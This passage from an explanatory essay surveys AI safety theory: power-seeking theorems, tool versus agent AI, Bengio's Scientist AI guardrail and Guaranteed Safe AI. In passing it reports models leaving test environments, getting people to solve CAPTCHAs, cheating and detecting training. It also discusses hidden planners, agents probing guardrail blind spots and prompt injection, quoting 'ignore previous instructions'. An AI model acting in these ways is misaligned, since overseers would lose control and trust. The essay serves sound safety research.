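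Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" function takes the network's input and output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a stock answer that the judge accepts. Every output then passes the judge, however the network behaves inside. The proof is easy because it requires only that the network halts. The hard part is writing the judge, a problem Melo and colleagues acknowledge but mostly set aside.

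This guarantee does not hold for agents. A program that feeds a model's output back in as its next input may loop forever, even though each step halts. The judge has also examined only single outputs, and a series of acceptable steps could add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, and a reward that shrinks over time so that an agent gains nothing by running on. The counter is much stronger, because a shrinking reward gives an agent a reason to stop only if training has made the agent pursue that reward. Training failed to do this with the coin-collecting agent.

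Melo and colleagues also claim that making a system halt makes its other properties checkable. This is true of their networks, because the inputs have a fixed size, but not of halting programs in general. For example, a program can take any even number above 2 and report whether it is the sum of two primes. It halts on every input, but determining whether it ever answers "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven. A system can also do a lot of harm before it halts, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned. They ran no experiments.

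### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an AI system can change its own code, a certificate of its safety may not apply to later versions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system, though the computing needed may be impossibly large. But he uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for some ways of rewriting programs, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will keep its safety status after the next rewrite.

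He concludes that only a narrow AI, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate. He also doesn't think a second AI could supervise the first, because the second would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

The conclusion goes further than the theorem, which again concerns every program at once. Developers could let an AI make only those changes that come with a proof. They could also put a fixed filter outside the part that changes, so that the network could keep learning indefinitely while every output still had to pass the filter. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem does not apply if a system may change itself only in certain permitted ways, but says that this restriction sacrifices some of its capacity to improve. Nobody knows whether the loss would be trivial or would include most of what makes self-improvement worth having.

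### From capability to goals

The argument about goals, unlike Rice's theorem, predicts how an AI will behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources, improve its abilities and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "instrumental convergence". The robot that has a reason to avoid being switched off before it fetches the coffee is a simple example.

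Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to explain why a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips, but it equally implies that a brilliant AI could have a good goal, or a modest one such as finishing today's task and then stopping. One of the main premises of the case for danger is therefore also a reason to think that safe superintelligence is possible. Omohundro and Bostrom describe a default that a design can depart from.

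Their argument also starts from an AI that already has a goal. To conclude that every very capable AI is dangerous, one must also assume that capability brings goals with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say roughly this in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, because persistence helps solve hard problems. They point to OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and to another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

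Those examples, and the many cases of cheating since, are good evidence that a model with a task and some means of acting will look for ways around obstacles. The examples are weaker evidence about AI in general, because in both of them people had given the model something to accomplish. Bengio and others think that a pure predictor could become very capable without acquiring goals, and examples of agents pursuing tasks cannot show whether they are right.

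### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the instrumental-convergence argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple example, a robot can either shut down now or stay on and later settle in one of three rooms. It cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on is then the best choice in three cases out of four, because shutting down rules out the other three outcomes. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

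The theorems extend this to more complicated worlds. A reward function gives each state of the world a number for how good it is for the agent. Sometimes the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of all those open after a second action. If the numbers in any reward function are then shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first action is better in at least half of the shuffles that favour one action over the other, under the theorems' conditions. The proportion is higher when the first action's futures include many such copies.

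Turner and colleagues also define the "power" of a state. It is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the long run, a state that leads to a choice of three final outcomes has a power of 3/4, and one that leads to two has a power of 2/3. But optimal agents don't always favour states with more power. In one example in the paper's appendix, an optimal agent is less likely to move towards the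 state with power 3/4 than towards the one with 2/3. Turner and colleagues call seeking power a "detour" in such cases.

These results assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it always chooses the best possible action. Real AI systems meet none of these assumptions perfectly. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to agents that are nearly optimal, which relaxes the last assumption but does not remove it.

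A more serious problem is that the theorems count possible reward functions, and developers do not pick one at random. The proportion of them that favours seeking power is therefore not the probability that a trained AI will seek it. Developers could choose a reward that makes shutting down the best option. But most alternatives would favour staying on, so there is little room for carelessness.

Turner himself has argued against reading too much into results about optimal agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he pointed out that training uses reward to change a network, and that the finished network need not pursue reward. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and randomly chosen desires to test Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. He found a bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave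 more options later, but no general bias towards the other items on the list. He thought this gave only weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

The theorems therefore formalize a real danger. A very capable agent that plans far ahead for a goal its makers chose badly will often have a reason to keep itself running and its options open. The theorems do not apply to an AI that chooses no actions, and they do not settle whether designers can make an agent that accepts being switched off.

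### Why tools become agents

One way to avoid this danger is to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave every action to people. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are worth more money because they can act without waiting for a human. They will also be more intelligent, because they can decide for themselves which data to learn from, which experiment to run, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem, and making these choices well is part of thinking well.

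Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises a subtler worry in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan could be to have it pursue the goal itself. The tool would then recommend its own conversion into an agent without wanting to become one.

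In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler instead expected very capable AI to take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task. One might translate text, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system having a long-term goal or rewriting itself. Drexler argued that together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do.

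*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) describes how such services could take on large projects. Some models would propose competing plans, others would look for flaws in them, and people would choose one. Separate systems would then carry out parts of the plan, each with a limited budget and time, while others watched the results. Large human organisations already work somewhat like this. The whole arrangement acts in the world, but no single model sets the goal, approves the plan and also carries it out. Drexler still accepted that agents could be dangerous, and says the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated" in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

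### Agents and weather models

Branwen was mostly right on the commercial question, since by 2026 the leading companies were competing to build agents. The claim about intelligence also has some support, because agents that run their own code and read the error messages can solve software problems that a model answering in a single attempt cannot. The K2 Team's five specialists sound like Drexler's services, but the team merged them into one model.

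But these agents also owe most of their knowledge to pretraining, which involves no action. This counts against the view that an AI has to act to become intelligent. It also explains why developers can so easily turn a tool into an agent by adding rewards and some scaffolding to a good predictor.

Narrow systems have performed very well without being agents. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from 39 years of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours. It makes a ten-day forecast by applying this step repeatedly. Lam and colleagues found in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that it beat the best conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute per forecast. The model takes no actions and always halts, and people decide how to respond to its forecasts, such as whether to evacuate a town.

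Weather suits this approach unusually well because there are decades of good records, forecasts can be checked within days, and a forecast does not change the weather. But much of the work that companies want from AI requires trying something and responding to the result, as when an engineer fixes a program or a scientist chooses the next experiment. People could approve each step, but they would be slow, and they might soon approve everything without reading it. Drexler's open agencies are meant for this kind of work, but nobody has yet shown that one can match a single frontier agent on a long task, or that its parts would not start to cooperate in unintended ways.

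The dispute is about competition rather than possibility. Even if agents beat tools in the market, a safe tool could still exist and be worth having. Somebody might turn it into an agent, but the commenter who quotes Drexler points out that this danger seems to apply to every design. People who know how to build an aligned AI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

### Limits on a safe design

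Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, who is not optimistic about AI, that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. None of these arguments covers every possible mind, but each limits what a safe design could look like.

Because of Rice's theorem, developers cannot build a system first and count on a perfect safety test afterwards. Any guarantee has to come from how they built that particular system, including what it may change about itself, and they have to accept that the check will reject some safe actions. Instrumental convergence is a reason to avoid giving an AI far-reaching goals, or to make sure that an AI with such goals still accepts correction. The history of tools and agents suggests that developers will soon turn a safe predictor into an agent if adding a loop makes it more useful.

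Yampolskiy is also right that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence. Even without a proof that control is impossible, we would still need a design that works.

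## Can a powerful predictor be trained to have no goals?

Yoshua Bengio wants to build Scientist AI, an honest predictor that would forecast the effects of a drug, a law or another AI's plan without preferring any outcome, much as a weather model forecasts a storm. His group proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Most of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal. Bengio blames the misbehaviour of current agents on training them to imitate people and rewarding them for outcomes, and the design tries to avoid both.

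In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients: the actions open to a system, a tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and intelligence. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible with very little of the other two. Limiting the actions is easy, because the system's core can only output probabilities. But a system with goals could still choose its probabilities to influence whoever reads them, so the design's safety depends on whether training can produce intelligence without goals.

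### Recording who said what

Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text as today's models, but software would first rewrite that text as statements that are true or false. The software would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as "communication acts", which state who said what and when. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it.

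Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would start repeating them, while Scientist AI would only learn more about the people making them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that current models already mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed but said the models do absorb biases that most people share. The labels are therefore likely to help more with common errors than with fringe ones.

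In psychology, politics and history, nearly all the data would be claims, with few established facts. The design handles this with latent variables, which here are statements whose truth nobody has recorded. Whenever the data show that someone claimed X, the system must also estimate the probability that X is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to be the better explanations, because one fact can account for many claims. For example, if a compound lowers blood pressure, that helps explain a trial report, a patient's blog post and a textbook in another language.

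A user could then ask "is this drug safe?" and get a different answer than if they had asked "would a doctor say that this drug is safe?". But the system would have learned the factual form of question largely from mathematics, programs and scientific data, and what it learned might not apply to human affairs. Bengio told Wiblin that the system should give an uncertain answer in such cases. It could instead misunderstand the question and answer confidently. Bengio and colleagues treat this as something to test, and suggest checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

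### What the Predictor estimates

The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one should hold after updating prior beliefs on all the data. In symbols, the target for statement y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n training records. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions.

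An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a claim. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of being safe. Its maker would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the maker's claim raises the probability only to about 54%. An independent trial then finds no problem, which would happen for 90% of safe drugs and 10% of unsafe ones. This raises the probability to about 91%. Repeating the maker's claim a hundred times would add almost nothing.

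Nobody can do this calculation exactly for all of human writing, so the network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest", even when it is wrong, as long as its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of its computing power, and never on what the answers might cause.

A second learned component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions by proposing hidden causes or intermediate steps. For a mathematical conjecture, it might sketch a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the system averages over several explanations. The answer depends on these probabilities, and training penalises steps that don't fit together, whereas an ordinary model can write out reasoning that has little to do with its answer. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks what it proposes.

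### The guardrail

Ordinary software, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, controls what happens to each of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The Scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful outcome if the user sees that number. If that probability is 30%, the Scaffold withholds the prediction.

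The exact rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. For a harmful event H and an answer q, the Scaffold calculates

rise in risk = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It blocks the answer if the rise reaches a threshold, α. If the chance of harm in the toxin example were 1% without an answer, the rise would be about 3.7, well above any cautious threshold.

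The system's operators choose α and describe H in ordinary language. Bengio thinks this is a major advantage over designs that need a mathematical formula for harm. If a description has several plausible meanings, the Predictor should consider all of them, which makes the guardrail more cautious. The comparison assumes that saying nothing is the safe option. That is reasonable for a question about toxins but not for a system that warns nurses when a patient stops breathing. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

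### Training without regard to consequences

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle. Older proposals often started with a superintelligence and tried to contain it. Bengio told Wiblin that researchers also assumed an oracle would have to learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each prediction that came true. Such an oracle would have a reason to interfere with the world. It could lie to get more computing power and improve its later predictions, or it could make the world easier to predict, in the worst case by getting rid of people.

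One older remedy is to erase some of the oracle's answers at random before anyone reads them, and to reward the oracle only for those. Because nobody reads the rewarded answers, they can't be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues draw on this work, but they want a system that never develops preferences.

The main tool is consequence invariance, the property that training never selects a model for what its answers cause in the world. This rules out rewarding answers because users like them. It also rules out saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one whose forecasts do best after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but it is scored on how well it matches the posterior, not on which future it brings about. Developers may record what happened after a release and use it as data in a later training run.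 However, a company that kept building on its most popular models would bring back some of the forbidden selection, even if every training run obeyed the rule.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any relabelling of possible futures, σ, that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities in the prior. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every Predictor Q and every such σ. Suppose that J favoured Predictors whose answers led to one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. Swapping the two futures would then change the scores, so J would break the rule. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry itself.

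They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. If a consequence-invariant Predictor pulls the marker towards +5 from one position, it must pull equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image position. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from every position, though it could steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

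The protection is limited by the symmetries available, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how many a realistic world would offer. The mirror image of an AI escaping from its developers, for example, is much harder to name than the mirror image of +5. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors, and they acknowledge that outsiders would find even that symmetry hard to check.

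### Forecasts that change the outcome

Bengio illustrates self-affecting forecasts with an election in which people trust the AI so much that they vote for whoever it predicts will win. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of winning if the system publishes "20%", and an 80% chance if it publishes "80%". Either forecast would be accurate, so a system with a preferred outcome could make that outcome more likely without giving a wrong probability.

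The Predictor avoids this choice because it only answers questions of the form "if the system published 80%, how likely would she be to win?". Each has a single answer, and no signal about the real result flows back into training. The Scaffold then looks for a number q that stays correct once people have seen it:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here "do" means that the system sets the published number, as opposed to someone observing it and treating it as evidence.

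Several numbers may satisfy this equation, as in the election. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (June 2026) points out that the choice between them has moved from the Predictor to the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues want explicit, audited rules for making that choice, such as preferring the forecast that is less likely to lead to harm. If neither candidate's victory counts as harm, that rule gives no answer, and any tiebreak written into the Scaffold would help decide the election. People could at least see the rule and object to it. The system could also refuse to publish a forecast.

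Sometimes no published probability can be accurate. Suppose a government will guarantee bank deposits only if the published chance of a bank run is at least 50%. The real chance is 10% with the guarantee and 80% without it. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold pick the number with the smallest mismatch. Among whole percentages, that is 49%, which is still 31 points too low, so publishing no number looks better here too.

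This depends on good answers to hypothetical questions. The system publishes only one forecast for each election, so nobody finds out what effect the others would have had. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. The July paper suggests practising on toy cases where a forecast affects the result.

### The safety bound

No training run will match the posterior exactly. The main theorem, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training stops at an imperfect Predictor that is also dangerous.

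The argument starts with a harmful event H, for example that the system has made itself harder for people to inspect or shut down. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into narrow "loss bands" according to how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random and untrained. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. Then at every training step t,

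νₜ(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where νₜ is the probability distribution over the Predictors that training might have produced by that step.

The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands cannot be higher either. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead a trillion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would be useless. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the value of the result depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that both are small.

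| Assumption | What it requires | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limited enrichment | Training multiplies the dangerous share of a band by at most C_bad | Informal argument from consequence invariance |
| Sparsity | R_shell is tiny | Informal argument from geometry |
| Honest target | Only the exact posterior gets a perfect training score | Requirement that developers must meet |
| Consequence-invariant training | Training gets no signal about the effects of answers | Requirement that is hard to check from outside |
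| Safety coverage | Training gives enough weight to questions about harm | Requirement that developers must meet |
| Neutral inputs | Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result | Assumed |
| Adequate guardrail | The exact posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within A_safe | Needs checking for each use |

Formally, the theorem needs only limited enrichment and a technical condition that training never produces a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. The other assumptions make the bound small or the endpoint of training safe. An appendix gives a simpler result that does not need the enrichment assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior. This result needs accuracy and an adequate guardrail, and it does not guarantee safety partway through training.

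The posterior also determines what is considered dangerous. If the training data contain no evidence of a new hazard, a Predictor could count as safe under the theorem and still cause a disaster.

### Twenty errors or one

The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to pass 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

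Another appendix gives a more careful version, in which the dangerous share of a loss band after training is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

Training, the random starting point and the number of different routes to harm can each raise the share, and the first three terms measure by how much. The last term measures how rare dangerous Predictors are. It grows with d_B, roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million questions, 100 of them matter for a particular harm, and a Predictor is dangerous only if at least 1% of its total squared error falls on those 100. On average, only 0.01% would. The appendix's formula then puts the dangerous share below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰, before any increase from the other terms. But Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage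 can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary easily.

The probability of a harmful plan depends heavily on whether the errors it needs are independent. To use invented numbers again, if a plan needs 20 errors and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single flaw with a 1% chance would cause all 20, the probability is 1%.

On questions about the same subject, real networks probably resemble the second case more. A network uses the same weights for every answer, and it can handle new questions only because what it learned from others carries over. A guardrail that underestimates how suggestible lonely people are would do so in thousands of conversations. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways, which also suggests that faults spread. But they don't always spread. DeepMind's chatbot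 Sparrow avoided racism in factual answers but not in verse. Scientist AI would encourage learning to carry over, because it has to predict the future using causal mechanisms it learned from past data. That should make it more accurate, but one wrong mechanism could spoil many answers.

Even a shared flaw is dangerous only if it hides the relevant harm, leaves most other answers accurate and goes undetected in testing. Most flaws would fail at least one of these conditions. The theorem also holds when errors are correlated, because R_shell counts every dangerous Predictor, whatever the cause. But R_shell could then be one in a million or one in a hundred, and no one has estimated it for any real network.

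Bengio described the guarantee to Wiblin as protection against anything that a random network could do only with incredible luck, and asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical one outputs nonsense and could do very little harm, but the theorem compares a trained Predictor with random networks in the same loss band. A random network that predicted as well as a trained one would be extremely rare and just as capable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare even among these networks.

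They propose testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. The search could miss dangerous networks, so finding none would not confirm it.

### A planner inside the predictor

An older objection to oracles is that the best predictor might be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their expected effects. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter replied that this assumes someone has put an agent in a box and told it to predict, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The counterargument was that the best-fitting model may still turn out to be a consequentialist, because planning is such a general skill.

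This applies to Scientist AI, which would have to predict people and machines that make plans. Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling a planner is different from being one. A hidden planner would have to give the guardrail a coordinated set of wrong answers, which would worsen its training score, and nothing in training would reward it for the effects of those answers. But the penalty might be very small if the planner answered honestly until a rare opportunity arose. The reply therefore depends again on such Predictors being rare. It also depends partly on seeing what the network has worked out, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues accept they have not fully solved.

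The posterior could also be a problem if the best explanation of the data involved a malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues think this would make the system more cautious, because a Predictor that assigned a high probability to such an agent would also predict that it would do harm, and the guardrail would block more answers. People might also discover the explanation by questioning the system about its data.

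### Gaps around the Predictor

The safety argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or several problems closer to the design itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve but don't have a finished method for labelling it. Bengio expects a small percentage of wrong labels to matter little. Deliberate fraud is more worrying, because a fabricated measurement could enter the data as a fact, whereas a false claim would enter only as something somebody said.

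The same labels should help against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. Scientist AI treats "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection. They leave a full treatment of prompt injection, and of how several Predictors interact, for later.

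Small risks can also add up. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01, and the system gives 1,000 answers. If the effects simply add, the total rise is almost 10, enough to turn a chance of one in a million into about 2%. Developers would therefore need a risk budget for the whole period of use as well as a safe limit for each answer. The July paper mentions such budgets but does not work one out.

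The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one layer in a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. This fits LawZero's plans. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first monitor other companies' agents and block their riskier actions, with working products planned for 2027. A Predictor trained differently from a company's own model might catch failures that the company's model would miss or treat as acceptable. But an agent trained against the guardrail could look for its blind spots, and Bengio thinks no guardrail can win a fully adversarial contest.

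### From predictor to agent

Companies want AI that acts, and Bengio plans to offer a version that does. An honest Predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule. Software can get this estimate for many possible actions and choose the best one. The system could also choose scientific experiments by estimating which would do most to settle a question without hurting anyone. This partly answers the argument that oracles will fall behind because they can't explore.

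An agent that searches for the best action can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, and the agent considers 100,000 harmful plans that would achieve its goal, about ten will get through. The agent may well choose one of them, because plans that ignore safety often achieve the goal more easily.

Bengio proposes using one network for both jobs and controlling how it learns each. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate well. This should help with errors where the network's estimated uncertainty is high, but it would do less about confident errors. Anything the network has learned wrongly would also affect both jobs.

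Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics will give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The July theorem covers only the Predictor and its guarded answers, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out the safety of agents built on top. They add that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), agentic extensions are the subject of current research. For now, the guarantee does not extend to the agent, but the design would still have the more modest benefit of putting the agent's goal in software that people can inspect.

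### What LawZero has tested

The one experiment among the publications on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise. The models could identify which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes blank out activity during training, a model might learn to detect when it is in training. That possibility is a reason to want a design whose safety doesn't depend on hiding training from the model.

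Bengio described two kinds of test to Wiblin. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a large existing model with the new objective and the labelled data. Deception should fall as this extra training goes on, without a loss of ability. The second approach is much cheaper than building a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to a Predictor trained from the beginning.

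Bengio expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current models, because a system that learns cause and effect should perform better when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

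LawZero's early work has shown that it will be hard to tell whether Scientist AI training makes models less capable. When its researchers gave open models a little extra training on anything, most of them scored worse on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspects that the developers had tuned those models too closely to the tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training could therefore mean that the method made the model less capable, or only that the original scores were too high.

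## Can an AI's outputs be proved safe before they are used?

Bengio's guardrail would block an action if a neural network estimated that the action was too likely to cause harm. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to replace that estimate with a mathematical argument that people can check. A powerful AI could propose a plan, a program or a controller for a machine, but nobody would use it until separate software had confirmed a proof that it was safe. The AI's intentions would then matter much less, because a scheming AI would have to meet the same standard of proof as an honest one.

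Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, named the approach in 2024. In their paper, they classed Bengio's early work on a cautious predictor as part of the same family of approaches.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about the world requires a world model, a mathematical description that predicts the effects of each action. A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier checks whether the AI would meet it if the world behaved as the model predicts.

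In symbols, π is the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks an action after a given series of observations, and m is the world model. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier V calculates this score or puts limits on it. People may use the AI only if

V(π, m) falls in a permitted range,

for example below one in a million.

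The model can cover a range of possible futures without predicting which one will happen or how likely each one is. For example, an engineer may be sure that a country will use between 20 and 40 gigawatts of electricity this evening but have no idea how likely each figure is. The model can then include the whole range, and the proof has to hold for the worst figure in it. Modellers can treat human behaviour the same way, by allowing for many things a person might do instead of guessing which one they will choose.

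Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. A high level may therefore be much harder to reach than a low one, and a level for one component does not correspond to the same level for another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
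| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks from outside |
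| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a measure of how much remains unchecked |
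| 9 | | | Reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

Red-teaming and most other current safety tests are in the lower half of the verifier column. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

The specification column shows how hard it is to write down what "safe" means. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language, because he doubts that anyone can put it into a formula. The 2024 paper sketches a formula in an appendix, under which an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose outcomes for a town's electricity supply are scored from 0 to 1, the default is 0.7, and a controller cuts off one district, for a score of 0.4. The cut caused harm if the controller could have bought power from a neighbouring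 region and achieved 0.8, but not if every alternative would have scored 0.4 or less. The formula is precise, but someone has to choose the default and score every outcome, and the paper calls the formula only a starting point.

### A controller for the power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed balancing an electricity grid as one demonstration of this approach. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency falls when people use more power than generators supply and rises when they use less, and a large deviation can cause a blackout.

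In a toy version with invented numbers, an AI designs a controller that adjusts the supply once a second. If x is the present deviation from 50 hertz, then a second later

new x = x + u + w

where u is the controller's correction and w is the disturbance from changes in demand. According to the world model, w is never more than 0.05 hertz in either direction. The specification requires x to stay within 0.5 hertz of zero. The AI proposes a controller that always cancels half of the deviation, so u = −x/2.

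Engineers could look for failures by simulating this controller for thousands of days, but a proof can cover every possible day. Along with the controller, the AI submits a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes the proof easy to check. Here the certificate is a narrower band, 0.2 hertz either side of zero. If the deviation is inside the band, halving it leaves at most 0.1, and the disturbance adds at most 0.05, so the new deviation is at most 0.15, still inside the band. The same argument applies every second after that, so a grid that starts inside the band never leaves it and never gets near the 0.5 limit.

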